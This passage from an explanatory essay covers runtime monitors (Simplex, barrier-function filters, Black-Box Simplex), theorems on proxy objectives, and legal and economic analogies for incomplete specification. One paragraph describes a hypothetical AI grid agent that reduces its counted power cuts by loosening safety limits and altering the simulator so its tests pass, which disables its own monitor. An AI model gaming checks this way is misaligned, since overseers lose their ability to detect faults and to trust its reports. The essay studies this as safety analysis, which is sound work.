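"Everyone who asks for the printer eventually gets it" is a different kind of requirement, called a liveness property. However long someone has waited, the printer might become free at the next step, so the monitor can never declare a violation. Similarly, once a shop has taken a customer's money, a monitor can block every action except delivering the goods, but it can't make the shop deliver them. A monitor also can't enforce some policies because a single run doesn't contain the information it needs. For example, whether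 a program leaks a secret can depend on how its output would have differed if the secret had been different.

A monitor can't even enforce every safety property. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property, but halting the program doesn't stop the clock. The monitor could enforce a limit of a million program steps, because it controls the steps. Basin and colleagues (2012) added this distinction to the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, which is very close to the division between controllable and uncontrollable events.

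Monitors that can insert or suppress a program's actions, rather than only halt it, can enforce some properties beyond safety. For physical systems, though, *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* argues that ensuring progress toward a goal is essentially the same problem as designing a correct controller. A monitor that guaranteed such progress would therefore save its designers very little work.

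Schneider's theorem also relies on halting being acceptable. A halted program is safe because it sends no forbidden messages. Schneider sees no obstacle to using such monitors in safety-critical systems, whose requirements are mostly safety properties. But many physical plants keep moving after a veto, and something must still control them.

### The Simplex architecture

In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) presented Simplex as a way to install new control software while a plant keeps running. They applied it to a process that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

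Lui Sha, the computer scientist most closely associated with Simplex, explains the idea with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change any item. A checker then goes through the result once to see whether it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that a person could take the fast program's place.

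With a physical plant, there may be no way to check whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to check the state that the command would lead to. Designing a Simplex system takes four steps:

1. Engineers write down the limits of acceptable operation, such as a maximum engine speed. States within all the limits are admissible.

2. They design a simple backup controller and prove that it stabilises the plant.

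3. They work out the recovery region. This is the set of admissible states from which the backup could take over, keep the plant within its limits and bring it back to the desired condition.

4. They build a monitor and a switch. The monitor predicts where the unproven controller's next command would take the plant. If the plant would stay in the recovery region, the command goes through. Otherwise the switch hands control to the backup.

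The monitor must act before the plant reaches its limits. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 article of the same name, compares waiting until the plant reaches them to trying to prevent a collision by stopping a car just before it hits the wall. The state "working with a full tray" is forbidden for the same reason.

Engineers often find the recovery region with a Lyapunov function. This is a measure V of how far the plant is from its desired state, chosen so that V always falls while the backup is in control. If the backup takes over when V is at most c, V never rises above c. For a linear plant, V can be a quadratic function of the state, and the region where V ≤ c is an ellipsoid. Designers use standard optimisation software to find the largest ellipsoid that fits within the limits.

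A region that is too small is safe but causes needless interventions, so much later research has tried to enlarge it. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, find recovery regions for plants that mix continuous motion with sudden changes of mode. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* combines advance calculations with predictions made while the plant runs. On an inverted pendulum with a limited motor, this made the usable region more than twice as large as with an earlier method.

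Many of the demonstrations took place in laboratories. Sha's group put an inverted pendulum online and let visitors replace its controller while it was balancing. They could plant bugs in their code and watch the backup take over before the pendulum fell. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, applied Simplex to the camera system of a laboratory where model cars had been colliding. In later trials, the system reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time and stopped cars whose positions were too uncertain. These results show that the mechanism works on small plants that their designers understood well.

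Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses simpler control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which by then had been in use for over 25 years. Sha recommends that the normal controller keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller is stable. The evidence for the secondary controller is its long service record, which is weaker than a proof in one way but stronger in that it also covers errors in the model.

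ASTM's standard for run-time assurance, F3269, describes the same arrangement, with an input manager that checks incoming data before the monitor uses it.

### A monitor for a braking car

Suppose an unproven controller is driving a car toward a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The backup controller simply applies the brakes, which slow the car by 5 m/s every second. If τ is the delay before the brakes take hold, v the speed and b the deceleration, the car needs a gap of

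d = vτ + v²/2b.

With a delay of half a second, the car covers 10 metres before it starts to slow and another 40 metres while braking, so the monitor must act when the gap is 50 metres. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, it must act at 70 metres.

This assumes that the car holds a constant speed during the delay. But the monitor is there because nobody trusts the controller, which could be accelerating the car at that moment. A cautious designer would assume the car's maximum acceleration, for which the table uses 3 m/s².

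| Delay | Gap needed at constant speed | Gap needed if the car is accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 50 m | 57 m |
| 1.5 s | 70 m | 93 m |

Delay makes the monitor more restrictive even when the controller is good. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and its controller is set to start braking gently, at 4 m/s², when the gap is 60 metres. The car would stop after 50 metres, with 10 to spare. A monitor with a half-second delay would not intervene, but one with a 1.5-second delay would brake hard at 70 metres, which is a false alarm. At a gap of 50 metres, the faster monitor allows a speed of 20 m/s and the slower one only about 16. The time between checks also counts as delay. A monitor that checks ten times a second needs up to 2 more metres at 20 m/s.

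### Changing a command as little as possible

A Simplex car drives freely until it reaches the threshold and then brakes as hard as it can. A newer kind of monitor filters every command from the main controller, changing it only as much as safety requires.

Most such filters use a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

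dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Well inside the region, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. If h starts at h₀, it can never drop below h₀e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to what the main controller asked for. For a large class of plants the inequality is linear in the command, and a small computer can solve the problem many times a second.

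For the car, ignoring delay, h can be the gap minus the braking distance, d − v²/2b. The inequality then becomes a limit on the acceleration a:

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With α = 0.5 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the car may accelerate at up to 5 m/s² when the gap is 120 metres. At 80 metres it may hold its speed but not increase it. At 60 metres it must brake at half strength, and at 40 metres it must brake fully. The supervisor would not override a controller that was already slowing the car at least this much.

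A barrier function h has to exclude every state past the point of no return. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* calls the remaining states a safe set. Setting h = d doesn't work, even though all the car has to do is not hit the obstacle, because dh/dt is then just −v. The acceleration drops out of the inequality, and the filter has nothing to adjust. Finding a suitable function for a complicated plant can be as hard as finding a recovery region.

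### Checking the backup's plan at run time

Ordinary Simplex needs a proven backup. This rules out using many methods as the backup that work well in practice but are hard to verify, including neural networks and model-predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) removes this requirement with a design called Black-Box Simplex, which requires no proofs about either controller.

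The backup in this design generates a whole sequence of commands, such as "brake until stopped, then stay put". The monitor always stores one such plan that it has already checked. At each step, it simulates the main controller's next command followed by a new plan from the backup. If this sequence avoids every unsafe state and ends in one where the plant can safely remain, the monitor carries out the command and replaces the stored plan with the new one. Otherwise, it discards both the command and the new plan and carries out the next command of the stored plan.

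The safety proof is a short induction. The system starts with a safe plan, and at every step it either adopts another plan that has passed the check or continues with the one it has, so it always has a safe plan. A bad backup can't cause a crash, but if its plans keep failing the check, the monitor will overrule the main controller even when the main controller was right. A second theorem sets out when the main controller keeps control. Unlike the safety proof, it depends on the backup producing good plans.

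In one case study, model-predictive control kept a group of robots from colliding. In another, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. Monitoring adds computation, because at every step the monitor has to simulate the future with an accurate model of the plant and finish before the next command is due.

All of these designs suit learned controllers because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can retrain a neural network without repeating the safety proof. Some also run the monitor during training, where it is often called a shield, so that the network can explore without damaging the equipment. In a neural version of Simplex, the system retrains the network during operation and returns control to it once the danger has passed. Researchers have tried this on a rover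 in an obstacle field and on an artificial pancreas. By 2025, researchers describing Simplex routinely allowed for a deep neural network as the main controller, but they still assumed that the plant starts in a state from which the backup can meet the specification.

### What still has to be correct

These methods do remove the need to prove the main controller correct. But every guarantee in this section holds only if its assumptions about other parts of the system are right.

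One is the plant model. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes can only slow the car at 2.5 m/s². A monitor that acts at 50 metres, the distance calculated for a dry road, will let the car hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. Although each part works as designed, the wrong braking figure is a shared cause of failure, because it defeats both the monitor's prediction and the backup's braking. The designer could always assume a wet road, but then the monitor would act at 90 metres even when the road is dry. Robust control makes the same trade between coverage and performance.

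Physical damage can also change the plant so that the backup may no longer be able to control it. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that Simplex was designed for software failures. Their version combines Simplex with robust control so that the backup can tolerate some changes in the plant.

Sensors matter just as much. If the car's sensor reads 10% too high, the monitor acts at a true gap of about 45 metres and the car hits the obstacle at nearly 7 m/s. Crenshaw acknowledges that the early pendulum system couldn't have prevented a fall caused by a corrupt sensor. Detecting the obstacle is a large part of the difficulty for an automated car, and a monitor that did this itself might need software as complicated as the controller's. *Certified Control* describes a design that avoids this by making the main controller send the monitor evidence for each proposed action, such as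 selected readings from its laser scanner. The monitor only checks the evidence, which is much easier than finding it, so the monitor can stay small. The designers tried this in simulation and on a small racecar. It still relies on the scanner's readings being genuine.

The switch needs its own proof. Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the backup or the switching software, that the backup always runs on time, and that it works under all the faults the designers have assumed. Schneider adds that a monitor is useless if the program can write to the monitor's memory or act undetected. Reliability models address how often a real monitor fails and whether it fails at the same time as the controller.

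The list of unsafe states must also be complete. Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the monitor's definition of "send" covers every way the program can send something, including any buried deep in the system. Even a specification with a mathematical proof can leave out a lot. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* explains that a car following Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for automated cars, won't cause an accident. The proof assumes that other drivers obey the law and that no pedestrian jumps out where there is no crossing. It therefore establishes that the car won't be to blame for a crash, but the car could still be in one.

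So monitoring still requires correct rules, but there are fewer of them and they change less often. For the braking car, the monitor's set is far smaller because it covers only speed, gap, delay and braking rate, while the controller's rules must cover driving as a whole. The difference is smaller when the plant is hard to model or the danger is hard to sense.

It also shrinks when there is no safe state. Sha describes a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. The patient is an unproven controller, and the pump can refuse a dangerous dose, though this leaves the patient in some pain. A car can't always make itself safe by braking, because stopping in the fast lane of a motorway makes it an obstacle to other traffic. The backup would have to steer to the hard shoulder, and the monitor would have to take account of lanes, mirrors and the traffic behind. Each addition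 makes the monitor's specification more like the controller's.

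## What it costs to write complete rules

To write a complete set of rules, a designer must think of every possible situation, including those that may never arise. Information theorists use bits to measure how much information the designer must supply. Economists compare the cost of deciding in advance what to do with the cost of deciding when the situation comes up. Proving that software follows the rules takes additional work.

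### How many bits a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a designer whose preferences are too complex to write down. At the start, the designer gives the controller a fixed proxy objective, which assigns an approximate score to every possible outcome. An outcome is a whole history, such as everything a computer system will ever log. The controller learns how its environment works and then picks the policy, or plan of action, with the highest expected proxy score.

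The paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the performance levels of two robots, each ignorant in a different way. The first is an untrained humanoid robot with no information about its environment or its goal, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but fairly harmless. The second is a superintelligent robot that knows its environment very well but maximises an arbitrary score. It would rearrange the world to suit that score, probably with terrible results.

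The main theorem gives the least information that a safe proxy can contain:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r* | The designer's true score for each outcome, between −1 and 1 |
| r̂ | The proxy objective, which also scores each outcome |
| I(r*; r̂) | The mutual information, or how many bits the proxy carries about the true scores |
| V† | The safety threshold; an average true score below it is catastrophic |
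| V̄ | The average true score when a capable controller maximises the best objective that contains no information about the designer's preferences or the environment |
| σ̄ | The standard deviation of that true score |
| p | The attainability of the easiest outcome to attain: the chance that a capable controller aiming for it would succeed, averaged over the environments that are possible |
| D(a ‖ b) | The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a probability a is from a probability b |

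In bits, D(a ‖ b) is a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, the baseline term V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, and the attainability p is one in a million. Then D is 0.5 log₂(50) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.3 bits. Dividing by p shows that the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits. A designer who conveyed preferences only by answering yes-or-no questions would have to answer at least 2.3 million of them.

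A simplified case from the paper explains why the two factors multiply. Suppose every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and only 1% are safe. The outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The controller will choose the outcome with the highest proxy score in the attainable group, so the proxy has to rank a good outcome first in all million groups. Raising the chance that the top-ranked outcome is safe from 1% to 50% takes about 2.3 bits for each group. The factor D is therefore the information needed to pick out a safe outcome in one group, and 1/p is roughly the number of contingencies the designer has to plan for.

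The number of contingencies matters far more. Making the baseline a hundred times smaller would raise the minimum from 2.3 million bits to only 5.6 million, while making the attainability a hundred times smaller would raise it to 230 million.

Even so, 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photograph. When Marklund and colleagues call the amount of information prohibitive, they mean much larger numbers. In their example, an AI agent maintains the software of an electricity grid. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes.

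The terabytes are hard to justify from the theorem alone, because D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long a description of one is. With a threshold of 0.5, D reaches one terabyte only if the baseline is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. The share of safe outcomes among all conceivable sequences of log entries might be that small, because nearly all of those sequences are gibberish, but a real grid would never produce most of that gibberish. The theorem assumes that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to whether it is good, which is doubtful for a system people built to be useful.

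### What the theorem assumes

The theorem also assumes that the true scores of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. People don't have to learn preferences this way, because someone who likes the bath at 40 °C will probably like it at 40.1 °C.

Marklund and colleagues deal with part of this problem in a second theorem. They group the outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell share the same true score and scores are independent across cells. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the easiest cell to reach. They argue that this may help very little, because if the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a cell are all attainable in exactly the same circumstances, the cell is no easier to reach than any one of its members.

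The minimum number of bits is far smaller if similar outcomes are attainable in different circumstances. Suppose each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, independently of the rest, and each cell contains a million outcomes. The chance that at least one outcome in a cell is attainable is then about 63%, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four.

The hot-water tank is close to this second case. No heater could make the water follow one exact temperature record to the thousandth of a degree, but almost any working heater can keep the water at the top between 60 and 65 °C, so the designer only has to describe that range. The theorem therefore gives a large number only if the acceptable outcomes for a complex system don't form big groups that are easy to reach. The paper gives reasons to expect that they don't, but no measurement, and it leaves more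 realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

Another assumption is that the designer doesn't know which possible environment is real when writing the proxy. In the simplified case, a designer who knew which group was attainable could ignore the other 999,999 and supply only 2.3 bits. Engineers learn some of this by testing a plant before they write its rules, and more by revising the rules once it is running.

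The objective must also be "consequentialist", the paper's term for an objective that scores only outcomes. The theorem doesn't cover objectives that score actions directly, such as training a system to imitate what people do. Marklund and colleagues think outcome-based objectives will be hard to give up, because they let a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

Finally, the controller has to be an extremely good optimiser that knows its environment and finds the best policy for the proxy, however strange. The paper notes that AI systems which stop learning before deployment don't explicitly optimise an objective while they run, and leaves open when such systems are safe.

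### Limiting what the controller can do

The same paper proves that a weaker optimiser can get good results from a poor objective. The controller now chooses a probability distribution P over policies, and it maximises

λ × (expected proxy score) − D(P ‖ P₀).

P₀ is a random choice among the best policies available to someone with no information about the environment or the true scores. The second term is a penalty for departing from P₀, and λ sets how hard the controller optimises. The controller ignores the proxy at λ = 0 and follows it more closely as λ grows.

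Marklund and colleagues call their result Goldilocks' law. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some positive λ for which the controller does better on average than any uninformed policy. This requires only that uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. A small amount of correct information then lets the controller favor the better ones without going so far that it finds the proxy's loopholes.

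The law doesn't specify how large the improvement is or how to find the right λ. In practice, developers keep a model close to its original version during training or stop training early. Both techniques also limit what the model can achieve.

None of this proves that monitoring works, because the theorem describes a controller with a fixed objective and no monitor. It can show that one way of writing complete rules is difficult, but not that another method is safe. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the controller should keep learning what the designer wants by receiving feedback, asking questions and observing its environment. They leave the conditions under which this would prevent a catastrophe to future research.

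Their grid example also shows how a monitor could fail against a capable optimiser. The agent's proxy objective counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most of the power cuts are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading passes a safety limit. The agent reduces the count by loosening the limits and keeps passing the tests by altering the simulator. The protective shutdowns are the grid's monitor, and the proxy rewards the agent for disabling it, so a monitor can help here only if the agent can't change it.

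### Writing a rule or deciding each case

Legal scholars have long studied how much of a law's content to settle in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes two kinds of law by when somebody works out what they require. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 70 miles per hour. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves that decision to the driver who has to follow it or the court that has to apply it.

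Rules usually take more work to create than standards, because lawmakers have to study the problem first. With a standard, each driver and each court has to repeat some of that work, so standards usually take more work to use. The choice between them therefore depends on how often the question comes up.

Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone uses it, while a standard costs 10 to write and 5 per use. After n uses, the rule has cost 100 + n and the standard 10 + 5n. The standard is cheaper for up to 22 uses, when it has cost 120 against the rule's 122. From the 23rd use onward the rule is cheaper, at 123 against 125.

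Kaplow adds that people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires. If extra mistakes added an average of 3 to the cost of each use of the standard, the rule would be cheaper overall from the 13th use. Change favors the standard. Without those mistakes, if new technology made the rule obsolete after every 20 uses, each version would cost 120 in total, compared with 100 for using the standard 20 times, and the rule would never become cheaper.

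This reasoning favours writing rules for common situations and leaving rare ones until they happen. However, a rare situation may be the most harmful. With the same figures, a question that comes up once costs 101 under a rule and 15 under a standard. But if the lack of a rule could lead to an accident costing 1,000, the rule is worth writing when it would reduce the chance of that accident by more than 8.6 percentage points. The designer can make this calculation only for situations somebody has already thought of.

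A standard is different from a monitor. Kaplow separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. The 98 °C limit on the hot-water tank's cut-out is very simple, but it is as much a rule as the heating timetable because an engineer chose it in advance. A court deciding whether a landlord took reasonable care of a tank applies a standard, and it may consider the pipework, the age of the tenants and the price of a new thermostat.

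Most automatic monitors enforce short rules written in advance, and short rules save money because there is less to write. A human supervisor can apply a standard instead, which saves the cost of foreseeing every case but makes each decision slower and more expensive. A human supervisor is therefore a poor substitute for a rule that a system applies thousands of times a day, but may be a good substitute for one it applies once a year.

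### Regulation before harm and liability after it

Governments face a similar choice over dangerous activities. They can require precautions in advance, or they can let people sue for damages after an accident and rely on that threat to make firms careful. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four conditions that determine which is better.

| Condition | Favours regulation | Favours liability |
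|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The authority knows more than the firm | The firm knows more than the authority |
| Ability to pay | The harm could exceed everything the firm owns | The firm could pay for all of it |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can't trace the harm to its source | Victims can easily identify who caused it |
| Administrative cost | Lawsuits would be frequent and expensive | Accidents are rare, so few cases reach a court |

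The last condition often favours liability, because inspectors have to check even the firms that never have an accident, while courts deal only with those that do. But each court case can be expensive. Shavell counts the lawyers' fees, the litigants' time and the cost of running the courts.

Shavell argues that existing law broadly fits these conditions. Governments leave many everyday risks mainly to lawsuits, but they heavily regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. Harm from these hazards is often spread over many people, hard to trace, and more than the polluter could pay for.

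A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), turns the argument into a mathematical model. Each firm spends an amount x on care, which reduces the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. A firm that faces only liability instead minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that victims sue and y is what the firm owns. If q is below 1, or the harm exceeds y, the firm spends too little. The regulator knows the range of risks that firms create but not the risk each one creates, so it has to set one standard for all of them.

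An example with invented numbers shows how these weaknesses interact. Suppose the chance of an accident is 1/(1 + x), and that half of all firms could cause harm of 100 and the other half harm of 1,600. Every firm can afford to pay, but victims sue successfully only 36% of the time.

| Policy | Care by a low-risk firm | Care by a high-risk firm | Average cost of care and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 9 | 39 | 49.0 |
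| Regulation only | 28 | 28 | 57.3 |
| Liability only | 5 | 23 | 55.7 |
| Both, with a required minimum of 9 | 9 | 23 | 54.3 |

Regulation alone makes low-risk firms spend three times what they should and lets high-risk firms spend too little. Liability alone at least makes high-risk firms spend more than low-risk ones, because each firm knows its own risk. Combining the two costs the least. The regulator can cut the required minimum from 28 to 9 because the threat of lawsuits makes high-risk firms do more than the minimum.

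This is why Shavell concludes that using both regulation and liability is generally best, but there are exceptions. If victims in this example sued successfully only 4% of the time, liability would lead the high-risk firms to spend only 7. Any sensible minimum would be higher than that, so liability would add nothing, and the regulator should return to requiring 28. If victims always sued and firms could always pay, regulation would be unnecessary. The model also ignores administrative costs, which count against using both.

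Shavell's model supports combining a simple mandatory rule with later correction, but it only partly carries over to machines. The threat of liability changes the behaviour of the people who make and install thermostats before an accident happens. The thermostat can't respond to that threat, so a monitor has to stop the machine directly.

The conditions have close counterparts, however. Harm that a firm can't pay for resembles harm that no correction can undo, such as a death. Harm that nobody traces resembles a miss. In both cases the designer has more reason to get the rules right in advance. Knowledge that only the firm has resembles knowledge available only while a system is running, such as whether the road is wet. This favours leaving some decisions until then.

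Courts can also make mistakes, which Shavell's basic model leaves out. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable verdicts put firms at risk even when they behave well, and so discourage useful activity. They propose that the government estimate each firm's risk in advance and set a safety standard accordingly. A firm that complies would then face smaller penalties or, in some cases, no liability. The engineering equivalent of a wrongful verdict is a false alarm. If a monitor often stops a machine for no reason, the machine may not be worth running, so it can be worth spending more on the rules and having the monitor intervene less.

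### How contracts work with gaps in them

A contract is also a specification. It sets out what one person, the agent, will receive for doing what another, the principal, wants. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies the reward for every action in every possible situation. A complete contract would align the agent's interests perfectly with the principal's, but real contracts are almost never close to complete.

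Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Although the promise sounds complete, the buyer and seller probably didn't mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

The paper reviews several reasons for these gaps. People fail to think of every situation, or they decide that thinking of more isn't worth the effort. Some terms would be expensive to enforce, and others depend on facts that a court couldn't verify, such as how hard someone tried. Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, argue that the objectives of AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons. They conclude that wrongly specified objectives are routine and largely unavoidable, rather than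 the result of careless engineering.

Adding a correct rule to an incomplete set can make the result worse. The paper describes a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about agents who have several tasks, only some of which can be measured. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may produce better teaching, even though it leaves out a measure that is accurate and easy to use. Similarly, a self-driving car rewarded strongly for speed may do worse at letting other drivers merge.

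People nevertheless manage to work under incomplete contracts. The paper explains how with an example adapted from earlier AI safety research. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and its objective rewards it only for moving boxes. Later, someone puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its objective gives the vase no value.

A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker knows it has implied terms. Breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job, getting a bad reputation or feeling guilty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that outside norms and courts fill the gaps in human contracts. People are willing to sign incomplete contracts because these let both sides predict roughly how a neutral third party would complete them.

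Replacing the missing term with a general rule, such as "change as little as possible", doesn't solve the problem. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured patients need urgently, the worker should ignore the vase. But the vase might also be sacred to those patients. The paper argues that writing down all of a community's norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract. It proposes building AI systems that can predict what the people around them would condemn and count that condemnation against an action.

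This resembles monitoring because the corrections come from outside the contract. But the worker avoids the vase by predicting how other people would respond if it broke, so most of the benefit comes from a better controller. If the worker couldn't make that prediction, a court could only award damages after the vase broke. A monitor beside the robot would need the information that is missing from the robot's objective, namely how to recognise the vase and that it matters.

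Contract theory also has results about who should decide when a contract leaves something open. If two firms can't specify every decision, their joint profit is highest when control of the assets goes to the one whose unspecified decisions affect that profit more. This is a reason not to always give the supervisor the last word. In a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, an agent has less reason to learn about its situation if the principal has both the right to overrule it and the information to do so. By the same reasoning, a closely supervised human operator has less reason to investigate problems. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard the application to powerful AI systems as speculative.

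The paper's central claim, that any robust solution for AI will need norms from outside the objective, is a conjecture based on an analogy. The analogy explains well why gaps occur, but it helps less with filling them, because people learn norms from childhood and feel guilt and shame, and an AI system would need some substitute.

### When a gap does no harm

One reply to these arguments is that an incomplete specification is not always harmful. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves describe cases in which people could write a complete contract but shouldn't. If the parties expect to learn more later, they may do better to leave a term open than to commit to a decision while they know less. They can then renegotiate the term or let a court with better information decide it.

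Gaps are also often harmless because the controller has few ways to exploit them. Marklund and colleagues say that most known cases in which AI systems exploited their objectives were benign, and that designers could typically fix the objective afterwards. A thermostat's specification leaves out nearly everything people care about, but the thermostat can only turn one heating element on and off. A controller that can rewrite safety limits or alter a simulator has many more ways to exploit the same omissions. A designer can therefore make an incomplete specification safer by restricting the controller's actions, which may take less work than completing the specification.

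Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that research on specification errors can show that a system can fail in particular ways, but cannot by itself establish the probability of extinction or of a permanent loss of human control. Establishing that probability would also require an account of how the failure spreads and why nobody stops it.

The reply has limits, because a gap can matter even when the controller is simple and isn't exploiting anything. The thermostats in the experiment by Roman and colleagues could not search for loopholes, yet the bottom of the tank stayed lukewarm. An engineer who didn't know about that layer would have had no reason to write a better rule or put a temperature alarm there.

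## Calculating the reliability of a monitored system

A monitor reduces risk only if the failures it catches would have done more harm than the false alarms it adds. Engineers can calculate this balance from a few probabilities. The hard part is estimating those probabilities credibly, because some are far too small to measure by running the system and counting failures.

### One catastrophe in a billion hours

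US aviation rules require any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's guidance on this rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines that as a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that a tenth of them came from aircraft systems. They therefore wanted all of Concorde's system failures together to cause less than one such accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

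Littlewood and Rushby derive the target another way, from the size of a fleet. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years fly about ten million hours in total. If the aircraft have ten systems, each with ten catastrophic failure conditions, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives each condition a 1% chance of occurring during the life of the fleet. If all hundred conditions only just met the target, they would cause one catastrophe on average, so the target is less extreme than it sounds.

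The FAA warns that a calculated probability is not sufficient by itself. No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, and a design with a calculated failure probability of 10⁻⁹ doesn't comply if experience indicates that such a failure can happen.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take to demonstrate a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. One copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

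One failure is also too little evidence. If the testers stop at the first failure and set the pass mark so that they reject a good system only 5% of the time, they would pass a system ten times worse about half the time. Waiting for three failures cuts that error to about 2%, but takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

Developers normally fix bugs as they find them, so Butler and Finelli also checked whether testers could use the trend in failure rates to shorten the test. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% with one bug removed to 0.08% with six removed. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

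Systems that seldom have to act are easier to test. If a system received one input a day, and testers could run each case in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing would take about 16 months. This doesn't help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second, but a reactor's emergency shutdown system is closer to the one-input-a-day case. Engineers rate such systems by their probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails when the plant needs it. Littlewood and Rushby think testing can credibly support values down to about 10⁻⁴. Testers would need about 46,000 realistic demands in a row without a failure to have 99% confidence in that figure.

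Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can show whether proof works better than redundant software only for systems of low or moderate reliability. Designers choosing between correct and monitored rules for the most critical systems have to extrapolate or rely on some other kind of argument.

### Why failure probabilities can't simply be multiplied

One such argument combines two modest probabilities of failure into a very small one. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two protection systems. Both are monitors, and either can shut the reactor down when measurements go outside set limits. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, partly because it also tests its own hardware. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the specification allowed the primary system to fail on up to one demand in 1,000. The secondary system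 is hard-wired and does much less.

Betts and Welbourne (1992) explain in *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* that each system has four redundant channels and acts when two of them agree. This arrangement tolerates a broken part, but not a design mistake that all four channels share.

Suppose the secondary system also fails on one demand in 1,000. If the two systems failed independently, both would fail on one demand in a million. But some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are difficult, and each system independently fails on a tenth of these and never on the rest. Each system still fails on one demand in 1,000, but both fail on one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate for independent failures. The correct formula multiplies the two failure rates and adds a covariance, which measures how far the same demands are difficult for both systems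 and which engineers can rarely estimate.

Knight and Leveson found in a well-known experiment that real programs do behave this way, and testing may not reveal it. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who concluded that the versions were independent would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

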